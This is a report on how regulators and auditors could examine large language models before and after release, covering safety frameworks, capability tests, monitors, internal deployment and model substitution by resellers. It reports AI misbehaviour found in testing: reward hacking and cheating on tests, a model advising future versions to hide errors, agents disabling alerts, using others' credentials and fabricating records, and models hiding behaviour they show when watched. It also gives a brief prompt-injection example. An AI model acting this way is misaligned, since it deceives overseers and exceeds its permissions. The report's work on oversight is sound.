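# Auditing Large Language Models Before and After Release: The Capacity Regulators Would Need

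## What it means to audit a large language model

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. This ability lets it answer questions, translate, write software and, with the right tools attached, carry out tasks on a computer. An audit of such a model is an independent examination of evidence about the model, the company that develops it or the products that rely on it. The auditor compares the evidence with a stated claim or standard and reaches a conclusion that others can act on, such as an official deciding whether to step in or a hospital deciding whether to buy.

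Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024), in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, trace the auditing of AI systems to a 2014 article by Sandvig and colleagues, *Auditing Algorithms*. Many later procedures dealt with one sector or one use, such as hiring software, where an auditor could say in advance what the software was for and which rules applied. A language model has no single purpose. One company trains it, and many others adapt it to uses the first company may never have considered.

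### How developers make a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific survey by over 100 independent experts, divides model development into six stages, which overlap in practice. Developers begin by collecting text and other data from the internet and filtering out duplicates and some harmful material. In pre-training, they run this data through a network of simple computing units. Whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm slightly changes the strength of the connections between the units. These strengths are the model's weights, and a copy of them saved during training is a checkpoint. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge.

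Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning), or they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones (reinforcement learning). Human raters judge the outputs, or, in mathematics and programming, software checks the answers automatically. Developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from increasing model size. An auditor who examined only the base model would therefore miss much of what the finished model can do.

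The developer then combines the model with other software to form a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that joins several models, such as GPT-5, to a chat interface, web access and content processing. Such a system may include a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers, so the user may not see an answer that the model would give. Other additions, which developers call scaffolding, let a model plan and use tools.

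The developer then releases the model, either as a closed-weight model, which outsiders can only send requests to over the internet, or as an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Access to closed-weight models is often through a programming interface (API), which other companies use to build products. After release, the developer keeps updating the system, often by fine-tuning the model again.

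For an auditor, the useful line between development and deployment is release. Until then, only the developer's staff and the people they invite can examine the model, whereas outsiders can at least test the product once it is released. The development stage therefore includes the data, training, testing, safeguards and the company's own use of the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines deployment more broadly, as making a system available for its intended use, even if only the developer uses it. Under that definition, deployment includes engineers starting work with an unreleased model, which is classed as development here.

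### The parts of an audit

Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Large Language Models*, define auditing as a systematic and independent process of obtaining and evaluating evidence about an entity's actions or properties and communicating the results to those concerned. By this definition, an audit needs an object, which may be a model, a company, a process or some combination. It also needs evidence, an examiner independent of the party being examined, and a conclusion. Finally, it needs criteria for judging the evidence, which have been the difficult part for language models.

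An auditor can check compliance with an existing rule, or ask more openly how a system works and what could go wrong. In 2023, Mökander and colleagues argued that compliance audits alone could not give adequate assurance because standards for language models had yet to emerge. Auditors now have more to check against. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which set out the risks they measure and how they respond. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues say auditors could also use California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They want auditors to verify a company's claims, and to judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The second task matters because a company can meet all its own commitments when those commitments are weak.

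To see how an audit differs from similar activities, suppose a developer claims that its new model will not help an untrained person make a nerve agent.

An evaluation produces a measurement. For example, a tester might ask a model 400 chemistry questions, have chemists grade the responses, and find that six answers contain usable help. That figure applies only to the version tested and the conditions of the test. A tester who makes little effort at elicitation, the work of drawing out the most a model can do, will get a reassuringly low number even if the model is capable of more.

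Red teamers act like attackers. They rephrase a harmful request or split it into steps that each look harmless, then list the methods that worked. An empty list is harder to interpret, since it may only mean that this team found nothing in the two weeks it had.

A certificate would show buyers that the model met a written standard, such as refusing 99 per cent of a fixed set of requests. Mökander and colleagues point out that certification requires a standard set in advance and institutions that protect the integrity of the process. Buyers learn whether the model passed, but have to trust that whoever wrote the standard understood the danger.

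In an inspection, officials visit the company to check whether the filter it described is running on the servers that customers use, and whether the test logs exist. Their findings apply to the day of the visit. Supervision continues all year, as it does in banking. A supervisor of this developer would ask for test results before each release, notice that refusals had dropped after an update in June, and tell the company to restore the earlier filter.

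The auditor may draw on any of this, but starts by establishing which version of the model the claim covers and whether "will not help" means that the model lacks the knowledge or that it has the knowledge and refuses. The auditor then repeats a sample of the developer's tests, checks that the version tested is the version on sale, reads the record of the decision to release and interviews the people who made it. The auditor might conclude that the claim holds for the March version with its input filter on, but that the evidence does not support it for the version that business customers receive without the filter. Outsiders can rely on such a conclusion within its limits, but how far depends on what the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels, to express how much reliance is justified.

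### Three layers

An auditor might examine more than the model itself. Mökander and colleagues sort what can be audited into three layers: the company, the model and the products.

A governance audit examines the company. The auditor reviews how it manages risk and quality, assembles a chronological record of how it designed, trained and tested the model, and identifies who is responsible for what, so that a failure can be traced to somebody's decision. Of the three kinds of audit, this one requires the widest access, to premises, documents, staff and training data. The full report goes to the company's management and directors and usually stays private, though law enforcers and the firms that build on the model may receive parts of it.

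A model audit examines a model's capabilities and limits after initial training and before anyone adapts it for a particular product. Because the auditor cannot know every future use, Mökander and colleagues suggest testing characteristics that bear on social or ethical risks, will carry over into products, and can be measured with existing tools. Their examples are performance, robustness to unexpected input, truthfulness, and information security (how hard it is to extract training data from the model). For truthfulness they cite TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions in 38 subject areas, but add that even a high score would not show that the model is truthful in a specialised field. The auditor needs the same access to the model and its training data as the developer has, but does not need access to the company's internal processes.

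In an application audit, the auditor checks whether a product's intended function is lawful and fits the uses for which the developer meant the model. The auditor also estimates the product's effects on users, other groups and the environment before launch, and monitors them afterwards. Sending inputs and studying outputs is often enough for an application audit. Mökander and colleagues would require governance and model audits for every company that develops and distributes language models. They would use application audits more selectively, with at least a summary of the results made public.

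The scheme depends on the audits at each layer informing one another. For example, a firm might build a chemistry tutor for schools on the model from the invented case. The governance audit has established that the developer forbids any use for weapons chemistry, and the model audit has found that refusals weaken in long conversations. The tutor's auditor therefore checks whether the firm has capped session length or added its own filter. If pupils still obtain dangerous answers, the logs go back to the developer, who should retrain the model and correct its documentation. The next governance audit checks that the developer has a working procedure for receiving such logs.

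Mökander and colleagues acknowledge limits to the approach in their 2023 article. Truthfulness and robustness are hard to measure, and a metric may fail to capture the property it is named after. No set of institutions existed to carry out the audits, and the article leaves open who should. Auditing the technology also cannot address some harms. If a capable model puts translators out of work, the model has not malfunctioned, and the remedy is political. Mökander and colleagues want auditors to work with the developer, because outsiders otherwise see too little, but they concede that this raises reasonable doubts about the auditors' independence.

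Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can assess each part of a company correctly and still misjudge the whole, which is a risk for any audit divided into layers. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still produce a harmful result inside software that chains many tool calls together, and strong safeguards on a flagship product are weak evidence about the safety of an internal tool with broader permissions. They propose a lead auditor who assesses the company as a whole, combining evidence on its models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. Mökander and colleagues allow a different organisation to audit each layer because each requires different skills. The two approaches are compatible, provided that someone is responsible for drawing the overall conclusion.

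### Two hard cases at the boundary

Suppose a developer's engineers start using a new model in January and the public gets it in June. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available for access or use exclusively by the organisation that developed it. They observe that the internal version may have different safeguards and permissions from the public one, and that the company may use it for its most valuable work, including AI research. Some of the risk therefore begins in January. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know little about this period.

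Whether the law covers internal deployment depends on interpretation. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed texts in the United States and the European Union and found that "deploy" could in most cases mean more than public or commercial release. Some definitions explicitly mention internal use. Their review dates from April 2025, so it does not cover later statutes. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) gives arguments for and against coverage under the EU's AI Act. Article 2(1) applies the Act to providers who put a system "into service", which could include doing so for their own use. Article 2(6) exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system is placed on the market or put into service. A company whose unreleased model writes much of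 its code could try to argue that this use is still development.

Auditors need not wait for lawyers to settle the point. Release is too late for the first examination, even though it is when outsiders can first examine the model for themselves. Under the three-layer scheme, the developer could commission the model audit in May, after four months of daily use, and still be on time. The governance layer does better because it covers high-risk projects that a company would prefer not to discuss in public. Stix and colleagues recommend testing before internal use begins, particularly for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. Brundage and colleagues include internal deployment in the scope of an audit. They would also have auditors examine how the company allocates its computing power, because auditors might otherwise never learn that an unannounced model was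 running.

In the other hard case, which is the reverse of the first, a model passes its audit, goes on sale and is then fine-tuned on several thousand chemistry papers. Although the model has already been deployed, fine-tuning is further training. It changes the weights, and nobody knows whether the model still refuses what it refused before until somebody tests it. The auditor's conclusion about the audited version does not carry over. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every audit finding to state the conditions under which it is valid and to lapse automatically when they no longer hold.

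Responsibility for the new version is harder to assign. If the original developer did the fine-tuning, it remains responsible. If a customer did it, Brundage and colleagues do not count the company that merely hosts the training service as the developer. They do count anyone who "significantly" extends a frontier model's capabilities, by further training or by adding major features such as tool use, but their definition sets no numerical threshold. A customer could use the same service for an afternoon to teach the model either a house style or advanced chemistry, and it would take a test to tell which. Responsibility is even harder to assign for models with open weights. Mökander and colleagues observe in the 2024 chapter on generative AI that people continually retrain such models and upload them again to platforms like Hugging Face, which makes it difficult to know which versions to audit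 and when.

### Four parts of capacity

To check the nerve-agent claim, a regulator would need four things, which together make up its capacity. One is the legal power to demand evidence, in this case the test logs and the record of the release decision. Independent evaluators mostly lack this power. Brundage and colleagues, surveying practice up to December 2025, found that participation was voluntary and that evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

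Even if a statute entitles an official to test the model with its filters off, the official still needs a login, a secure place to work and enough time before the release date. In that survey, most evaluators had only the access an ordinary user has.

Judging the evidence requires people who can recognise when a low score reflects a weak test, and the computing power to run a better one. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can recruit and keep enough of these people, which is one of their reasons for preferring private auditors. They also report that the British and American government institutes for AI testing found problems before release that developers then fixed, so governments may struggle more with the scale of the work than with the work itself.

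The remaining part is the authority to act. In Mökander and colleagues' scheme, an auditor who discovers that business customers receive the model without its filter can report this and recommend a remedy, but the developer decides what to do. Someone needs legal authority over the company to hold back the release or take that version off the market.

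## Auditing a model while it is being developed

Anyone with the authority to hold back a release needs evidence to justify doing so, and most of that evidence is produced while the developer is still building the model. A development-stage audit therefore follows the developer's order of work, from the policy that defines which risks are too great to the meeting where someone approves the release. The steps depend on one another. For instance, a tester who does not know what behaviour the training rewarded cannot tell whether a model behaves well in general or has only learned to pass the test.

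### The safety framework and its thresholds

The precautions in a safety framework take effect once a measurement crosses a threshold. The developer in the nerve-agent example might promise not to release a model that gives an untrained person "substantial help" with a chemical weapon unless safeguards block that help. Before checking whether the company keeps this promise, an auditor has to determine whether a breach would be detectable, because the same help might be substantial compared with a textbook but not with a search engine. The auditor asks for the written test that turns the phrase into a number and the date the company adopted it, because a company that chooses the number after seeing the results can pass any model.

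Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has a threshold of this kind for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, investigated how much Anthropic's own systems speed up its work. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the study (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI), METR found capabilities advancing at about twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that on her reading Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Somebody still has to decide whether a doubling is dramatic, and the answer might differ at the low end of the interval. The estimate also depends on which models are included. According to the commentary, including recent internal models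 raises it to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in the system card (the developer's report on a model's tests) for Anthropic's Haiku model.

An auditor also needs to know which document binds the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic. He objects that the third version of its framework dropped the company's unilateral commitment to slow or stop when it cannot provide assurance about risk, and that a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, an auditor who checked only the compliance framework could report full compliance without looking at the company's own use of its models.

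### Training data and reward signals

A developer may claim to have removed detailed weapons chemistry from the training data. A description of the filter is poor evidence of this, since the filter may have run on only some of the data or missed the same material in another language. The auditor can run known hazardous documents through the filter to see how many it catches, and search a sample of the data used in training for similar material. The auditor should also search that sample for questions from the developer's own tests, because a model trained on those questions may have memorised the expected answers, including the expected refusals.

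Reward signals, the scores that steer reinforcement learning, are harder to check. If the score for a programming task depends only on whether the software passes its tests, a model that tampers with the tests gets the same score as one that solves the problem. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training produces models that cheat to get high scores, and that penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

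His argument implies that a fall in detected cheating is ambiguous. Suppose a monitoring program flags cheating in 40 of every 1,000 attempts, the developer adds a penalty, and the count drops to 2. Either the model cheats less or the monitor misses more of its cheating. To tell which, the auditor has people read attempts that the monitor passed. If they find cheating in 15 of 500 such attempts, the monitor is missing cheating in about 3 per cent of all attempts, and most of the apparent improvement is not real. The auditor also checks whether the monitor's flags fed into the reward, because that would have trained the model towards behaviour the monitor does not flag.

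Some evidence exists only in training records. OpenAI found that, during training, its model GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI explains that it tracks such warning signs from step to step during reinforcement learning and uses them when deciding whether to continue, modify or pause a run. An auditor can compare the dates of the warning signs with the dates of those decisions.

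### Checkpoints

Developers usually test a checkpoint and then continue training it. The test results apply to the released model only if nothing important changed in between. To check whether the weights changed, the auditor can compute and compare digital fingerprints of the tested weights and the weights on the company's servers. If they differ, the auditor reads the log of the intervening training and repeats some of the tests on the final version. Checking the model's name is not enough, because a name such as "the March version" can cover several sets of weights.

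A series of checkpoints also helps show when a behaviour appeared, and so what may have caused it. If a model starts deceiving testers between two checkpoints, the auditor knows which stretch of training to examine. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, included pre-release checkpoints in its July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to its page on *Scheming research*, it looked for strategic deception, sabotage, and scheming that arises from what the model reads during a task.

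### Dangerous-capability tests and elicitation

Here the developer usually claims that the model lacks an ability, and a badly run test supports that claim as readily as a good one. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* lists abilities well beyond chemistry, including a model's ability to find and exploit security flaws, acquire resources, copy itself, and speed up AI research.

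Suppose the six usable answers to 400 chemistry questions in the earlier example came from a plain chat window, and that another team raises the count to 90 by giving the same model a search tool, showing it examples of good answers and letting it correct its drafts. An official who saw only the first figure would badly underestimate what a determined person could get from the model. METR has published guidelines for this kind of testing, which PulseAugur's *METR releases guidelines for eliciting AI model capabilities and risks* summarises. Testers make a basic attempt, study how the model fails, then work on those failures to see what the model could achieve. They also measure the model after some additional training, because people who misuse it may fine-tune it too.

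The number of attempts matters as much as the technique. If a model produces a working answer in one attempt out of 50, a tester who tries ten times has an 82 per cent chance of never seeing one, while someone who tries 100 times has an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one. An auditor therefore asks how many attempts the testers made and how much computing power they allowed for each.

The auditor also reads the failures. If 250 of the 394 unhelpful answers were refusals, the test mostly measured the model's willingness to answer. For the auditor to measure the model's knowledge, the developer has to supply a version without refusal training. Other failures may come from a broken tool or a time limit. Like refusals, these are not evidence that the model lacks the ability.

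Even good elicitation fails when the tasks are too easy. METR estimates how long a software task a model can complete, measured by the time a human programmer would take. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this requires some tasks that the model can do and some that it cannot. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR's estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. If a framework set its threshold at 40 hours, such a result could not show whether the model was above or below it. Lee adds that the tasks are self-contained and easy to verify, whereas much real work is neither.

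Scores can also be too high. Business Standard reports that METR found an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheating on difficult tests by accessing hidden information. If auditors counted those runs as successes, they would overstate the model's skill at the task, but they would lose evidence about how it behaves if they discarded them.

### Alignment tests and evaluation awareness

Alignment tests concern what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. They might test, for example, whether a model stays within its permissions when it could exceed them. In September 2025, OpenAI reported in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* that it and Apollo had found behaviour consistent with scheming in controlled tests of frontier models from several developers. Those tests showed that the behaviour could occur, but controlled tests do not measure how often it occurs in ordinary use.

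OpenAI now combines several kinds of evidence about how its models behave. Its fixed tests check, among other things, whether agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) get round explicit prohibitions, mislead users about obstacles, or obey unauthorised requests from other agents. OpenAI also monitors models at work inside the company. In one case it disclosed, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include security notifications and disabled the alerts. Finally, OpenAI runs "auditor agents", AI systems that repeatedly change a task in search of misbehaviour. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked progress, and fabricating records to replace lost ones without telling the user.

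Evaluation awareness can undermine any of these tests. If a model behaves better because it recognises a test, a perfect score shows only how it behaves in tests. A model can recognise a test from small clues, such as a file system with no old files or an obstacle that looks too convenient. OpenAI observes that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so a test can become less useful even if it stays the same.

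The effect can also make a model look worse in tests than in real use. OpenAI studied models with high rates of what it calls metagaming, roughly the habit of reasoning about what a test is for. To the company's surprise, these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI suggests that a model's guess about what the test is measuring helps explain the gap. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, even though the rates did not match. An auditor could therefore use such a test to compare two models, but could not treat the failure rate in the test as the rate in real use or correct it by a standard amount.

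One way to make a test harder for a model to recognise is to build it from real conversations. OpenAI takes de-identified conversations and has different models continue from the same point. For tasks that involve tools, it has another model simulate the tools' replies, but inconsistent replies can still reveal the simulation. An auditor can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

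Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a broader objection to auditing at this step. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and that outsiders can hardly tell whether training has taught models to game the published alignment tests. Companies also seldom make claims that anyone could clearly verify or refute. She values outside audits but thinks the science does not yet justify talk of "verifying". If she is right, an auditor will often have to conclude that the evidence does not settle the claim. That conclusion would still be useful to an official who would otherwise have only the developer's word.

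### What 300 clean trials can show

Suppose the developer makes 300 independent requests for help with a nerve agent, and the model gives no usable help in any of them. Let *p* be the true failure rate, the chance that a single request gets usable help. The chance of no failures in 300 trials is then (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when *p* is 0.0099, or about 1 per cent. If the true rate were higher, 300 trials would produce no failures less than one time in twenty, so 1 per cent is called the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. Dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately the same bound.

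Finding no failures in 300 requests is still consistent with a model that gives usable help up to 1,000 times in 100,000 such requests. To lower that bound from one in 100 to one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. If the 300 requests were rewordings of ten basic questions, the test might be worth little more than ten trials, for which the bound is 26 per cent.

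The calculation is valid only if the trials resemble real use. An auditor cannot take a random sample of what people will ask a model next year, the way an inspector can with a batch of light bulbs, and someone seeking a weapon will look for a request that works. An auditor who asks 300 direct questions in English learns very little about how the model would respond in a conversation that approaches the subject over 50 turns.

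It also assumes that the model behaves the same way when someone is testing it, which a language model, unlike a light bulb, may not do. Suppose the model recognises 270 of the 300 trials as tests and always refuses when it does. Only the other 30 trials then show how it behaves in use, and the bound rises from 1 per cent to about 9.5 per cent. If it recognises all 300, the trials give no bound. More trials of the same kind would not help, because the model would recognise those too.

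### Safeguards

A developer that cannot show that its model lacks a dangerous ability may claim instead that its safeguards will stop anyone from using that ability. These safeguards include the model's own refusals, filters on requests and answers, and monitors that alert staff. An auditor needs results for the model alone and for the whole system, with a record of which safeguards were on in each test. Without that record, a reader could mistake a finding about the model for one about the product. For example, when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in early summer 2025, they disabled some of the safeguards outside the models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) states this alongside the results.

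Suppose testers run a model on a simulated network with the developer's filters for hacking-related content switched off, and in 30 of 100 runs it attacks a computer outside its assigned task without being asked to. This would be evidence about the model's alignment as well as its skill, because the model exceeded its instructions. The rate would be more relevant to cases where a thief has taken the weights or where the filters are otherwise off, which may include some of the developer's own research. An auditor would want the same runs repeated with the filters on to estimate the rate for customers, whose requests pass through them. The auditor would also ask whether the model had recognised the simulation, which could have raised or lowered the rate.

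Several safeguards together can also look stronger than they are. Suppose the model refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests and a separate filter catches 95 per cent. If their failures are unrelated, one harmful request in 400 gets past both. But if the same unusual phrasing defeats both, as many as one in 20 could. Testing each safeguard separately does not reveal which case applies, so the auditor has attackers target the whole system and gives them time to adapt to what they learn.

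### Security of the weights and internal deployment

Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and train away its refusals. The auditor therefore checks the claim that a specified kind of attacker, such as a criminal group or a dishonest employee, could not copy the weights. A company may guard its main store well but leave copies on test servers, in backups or with a cloud provider, so the auditor asks for a list of every copy, including old checkpoints, and of every person and program that can read one. Hired attackers then try to get a harmless file of the same size out of the network. An audit that covers only human attackers would miss the company's own AI agents, which may hold the passwords they need for their work.

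Those agents are also the main subject of an audit of internal deployment. The developer may claim that it tested the model before staff began using it, limited its permissions and monitored its work. To check these claims, the auditor compares the date of the first internal use with the dates of the tests, reads the lists of permissions, and calculates what share of the agents' activity passes through a monitor. If a third of the activity bypasses the monitor, it will miss any problems there, however accurate it is on the rest.

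METR has tried such work at several companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk of "rogue deployment", in which agents run in ways their developer did not intend. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Separately, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and, according to METR, discovered several novel vulnerabilities.

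OpenAI acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour, that rare failures may take a long time to appear, and that when a safeguard blocks an action, the records don't show what the model would have done next. Its researchers also use the model for different tasks than its customers do. A month of internal use with no recorded problems is therefore useful evidence about internal use, but only weak evidence about the public product.

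### The assessments agreed at OpenAI

In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations to examine its models during training and internal use. Apollo plans to place a team of six inside the company for four months, on terms of access that critics told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) were too narrow. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the plan, the team will examine four claims about "subversion", meaning covert action against the developer's intentions:

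- Training did not incentivize subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Apollo can examine the claim about training by looking through records of reinforcement learning, including the model's reasoning and rewards. Attempts in which the model evaded a control and still scored well would count against the claim. The team can examine the claim about evaluations by querying checkpoints and running its own tests, and a single clear case of subversion would refute it. If the tests found no subversion, that result would be open to the same doubts as the 300 trials.

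The claim about internal use depends heavily on detection, because OpenAI can only have records of attempts that were detected. The claim about detectability is therefore the most important of the four. Reviewers of training records and test transcripts also rely on the model's visible reasoning, so if a model could plan a subversive act without writing the plan down, all the other findings would become less certain. Apollo intends to publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims, each with its methods and limitations.

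In its first assessment, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. According to the plan that Mowshowitz quotes, METR can sample relevant checkpoints, read records of the model's attempts in training and tests, and examine what the monitors flagged. It chooses its own priorities within the agreed limits, and can follow up a suspicious record with new searches and experiments. Choosing the largest run makes sense if more training of this kind gives a model more practice at exploiting its rewards, although results from one run may not hold for others. A further assessment is to test the monitors, following an earlier stress test.

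Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes a broader proposal for alignment assessments that METR made in October 2026, which outlines a method for understanding the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. The assessors would run their own experiments on unreleased models, ideally with the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would have, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. An assessor who suspected that a particular reward had taught a model to deceive could then retrain a checkpoint without that reward and see whether the deception went away. Reading records alone can show that the reward and the deception occurred together, but seldom that one caused the other. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assessment would be less expansive than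 the proposal.

The other two organisations have narrower tasks. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's post-training alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and correct faults. Goodfire also plans to publish findings, but work done mainly for the developer is closer to consultancy than to an audit others can rely on.

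### The safety case and the decision to release

A safety case organises the evidence the auditor has gathered into an argument. Its main claim is about a stated use, for example that customers can use the March version through the company's website without obtaining substantial help towards a nerve agent. Narrower claims, each with its own evidence and assumptions, should together make the main claim true.

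For the nerve-agent model, the developer might argue that the model lacks some of the necessary knowledge, that it refuses to give what it does know, and that a filter stops most of what gets past the refusals. The capability tests would support the claim about knowledge, the 300 trials would support the claim about refusals, and the red team's report would support the claim about the filter. A reader can then see what happens if one claim fails. If better elicitation shows that the model has the knowledge, the case rests on the refusals and the filter alone, and the developer needs much stronger evidence for both.

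An auditor tests the case by looking for ways the top claim could be false even if the lower ones are true. For instance, a customer might piece the help together from several answers, none of which a test would count as usable on its own. The auditor then looks for assumptions that several claims share. In this case, the evidence about knowledge and the evidence about refusals both assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. A model that recognises tests could underperform on those that measure knowledge and, on those that measure refusals, refuse requests it would otherwise answer. Both lines of defence could then fail together, even though separate tests support them.

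An auditor can also have the developer train a copy of the model to misbehave in a known way, then check whether the evidence in the safety case would have exposed the misbehavior. If the faulty copy passes, the original model's pass is weak evidence that it is safe. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be able to define their own measures and criteria, rather than only validate the company's selection. A developer that chooses every test can leave out those likely to produce unfavorable results without falsifying anything.

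How much of this an auditor can do depends on the material they have. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal risk report of August 2026, and they call the review relatively lightweight. Reviewers of such a document can find gaps in the reasoning and results that do not support the conclusion, but they cannot discover that the company left out a failed test.

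Finally, the auditor checks the decision to release. The company may claim that the responsible people saw the evidence and followed the framework, but a signed approval form does not prove this. The auditor therefore compares the time of the approval with the times of the test results, checks that testers' warnings reached the meeting where the decision was made, and asks what result would have led the company to delay. If nobody can name one, the tests had no influence on the decision.

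ITPro reports that OpenAI will not release the next model in its Astra series because the agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks. The company could still use such a model internally, and an audit tied to release would not cover that use. METR says in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that periodic assessments of a whole company look much more promising for misalignment risk than the current practice of assessing a single model when it goes public. An auditor making periodic assessments would ask who was still running a model, and with what permissions, even if the company had shelved it.

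## Auditing a model after it is released

After a model is released, testers no longer control what it is asked. Its millions of users paste in contracts and medical letters, stay in one conversation for weeks, and share ways to get round its refusals. The model also starts to read material that nobody has checked. For example, an assistant with web access might open a page where an attacker has hidden an instruction to forward the user's emails, and might follow it.

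Other companies also build on the model without being able to inspect it. A business typically starts each conversation with a system prompt, a text that sets the model's role and the subjects it should avoid. The business may also connect the model to company records or let it issue refunds. The developer keeps updating the model and its filters, sometimes without telling the businesses that depend on them.

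### Hosted services, products and open-weight models

An audit after release can examine the developer's hosted service, a product another business builds on that service, or an open-weight model. The hosted service is the model plus everything the developer adds to it, such as filters, monitors and default settings. The developer controls all of these and holds the logs, so it can supply most of the evidence an auditor needs.

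A product built on a hosted model adds the business's own system prompt, documents and tools, which can fail even if the hosted service works well. A shop's assistant might refuse every dangerous request and still give one customer's address to another because the shop connected the assistant badly to its customer records. The shop is responsible for that fault, but it cannot explain a change in the model itself.

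An open-weight model is a file, so an auditor can record its digital fingerprint and state exactly which file a finding covers. The developer cannot alter downloaded copies, but users can, and the finding does not cover the copies they alter. The developer also cannot recall downloaded copies and has no logs of how people use them. If it discovers a fault, it can publish a corrected model, but users decide whether to switch.

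A business that serves customers with an open-weight model can test its own copy and keep logs, so an auditor can examine that copy like any other product. The last practical chance to audit copies on private machines is before release, so it is especially important that this audit also tests the model after fine-tuning.

### Confirming which version is running

The service may behave differently after release even if the weights on the developer's servers match the ones tested before release. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) cites Anthropic's redeployment of its model Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. The auditor therefore also records the versions of the filters, the system prompt, the default settings and the tools.

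Auditors outside the company can often identify a model only by its name. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. It announced this in its changelog, but according to Facchini, the change could not be seen in the model's responses. An auditor who looked only at the responses could have tested gemini-3.8-flash and reported the results as those of gemini-3.7-flash.

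The risk is greater when a customer reaches the developer's model through a reseller. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. They tested three of these resellers by sending chosen questions to 24 model endpoints and comparing the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the endpoints failed this identity check. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82 per cent through the official service and about 37 per cent through the resellers. The lower score does not prove that a reseller had substituted another model, but a hospital that relied on the official score would have been badly misled. Passing the check does not show which model the reseller will supply next month.

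It can be hard to tell from answers alone whether a provider has substituted a different model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists possible substitutes, including a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy and a fine-tuned variant. *CertClaim* (2026) warns that a test built around one reference configuration may also mistake an honest change, such as a new system prompt, for a different model.

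*API-TAIL* (2026) tested a method designed to allow for such differences. Across 26 honest services offering two open-weight models, it raised a false alarm at most 6.9 per cent of the time. When a provider answered one request in ten with a different model, the method detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. At the highest false-alarm rate, an auditor who ran the test every day would get about two false alarms a month. An alarm is therefore a reason to ask for the provider's server records before making an accusation.

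### Safeguards, logs and misuse detection

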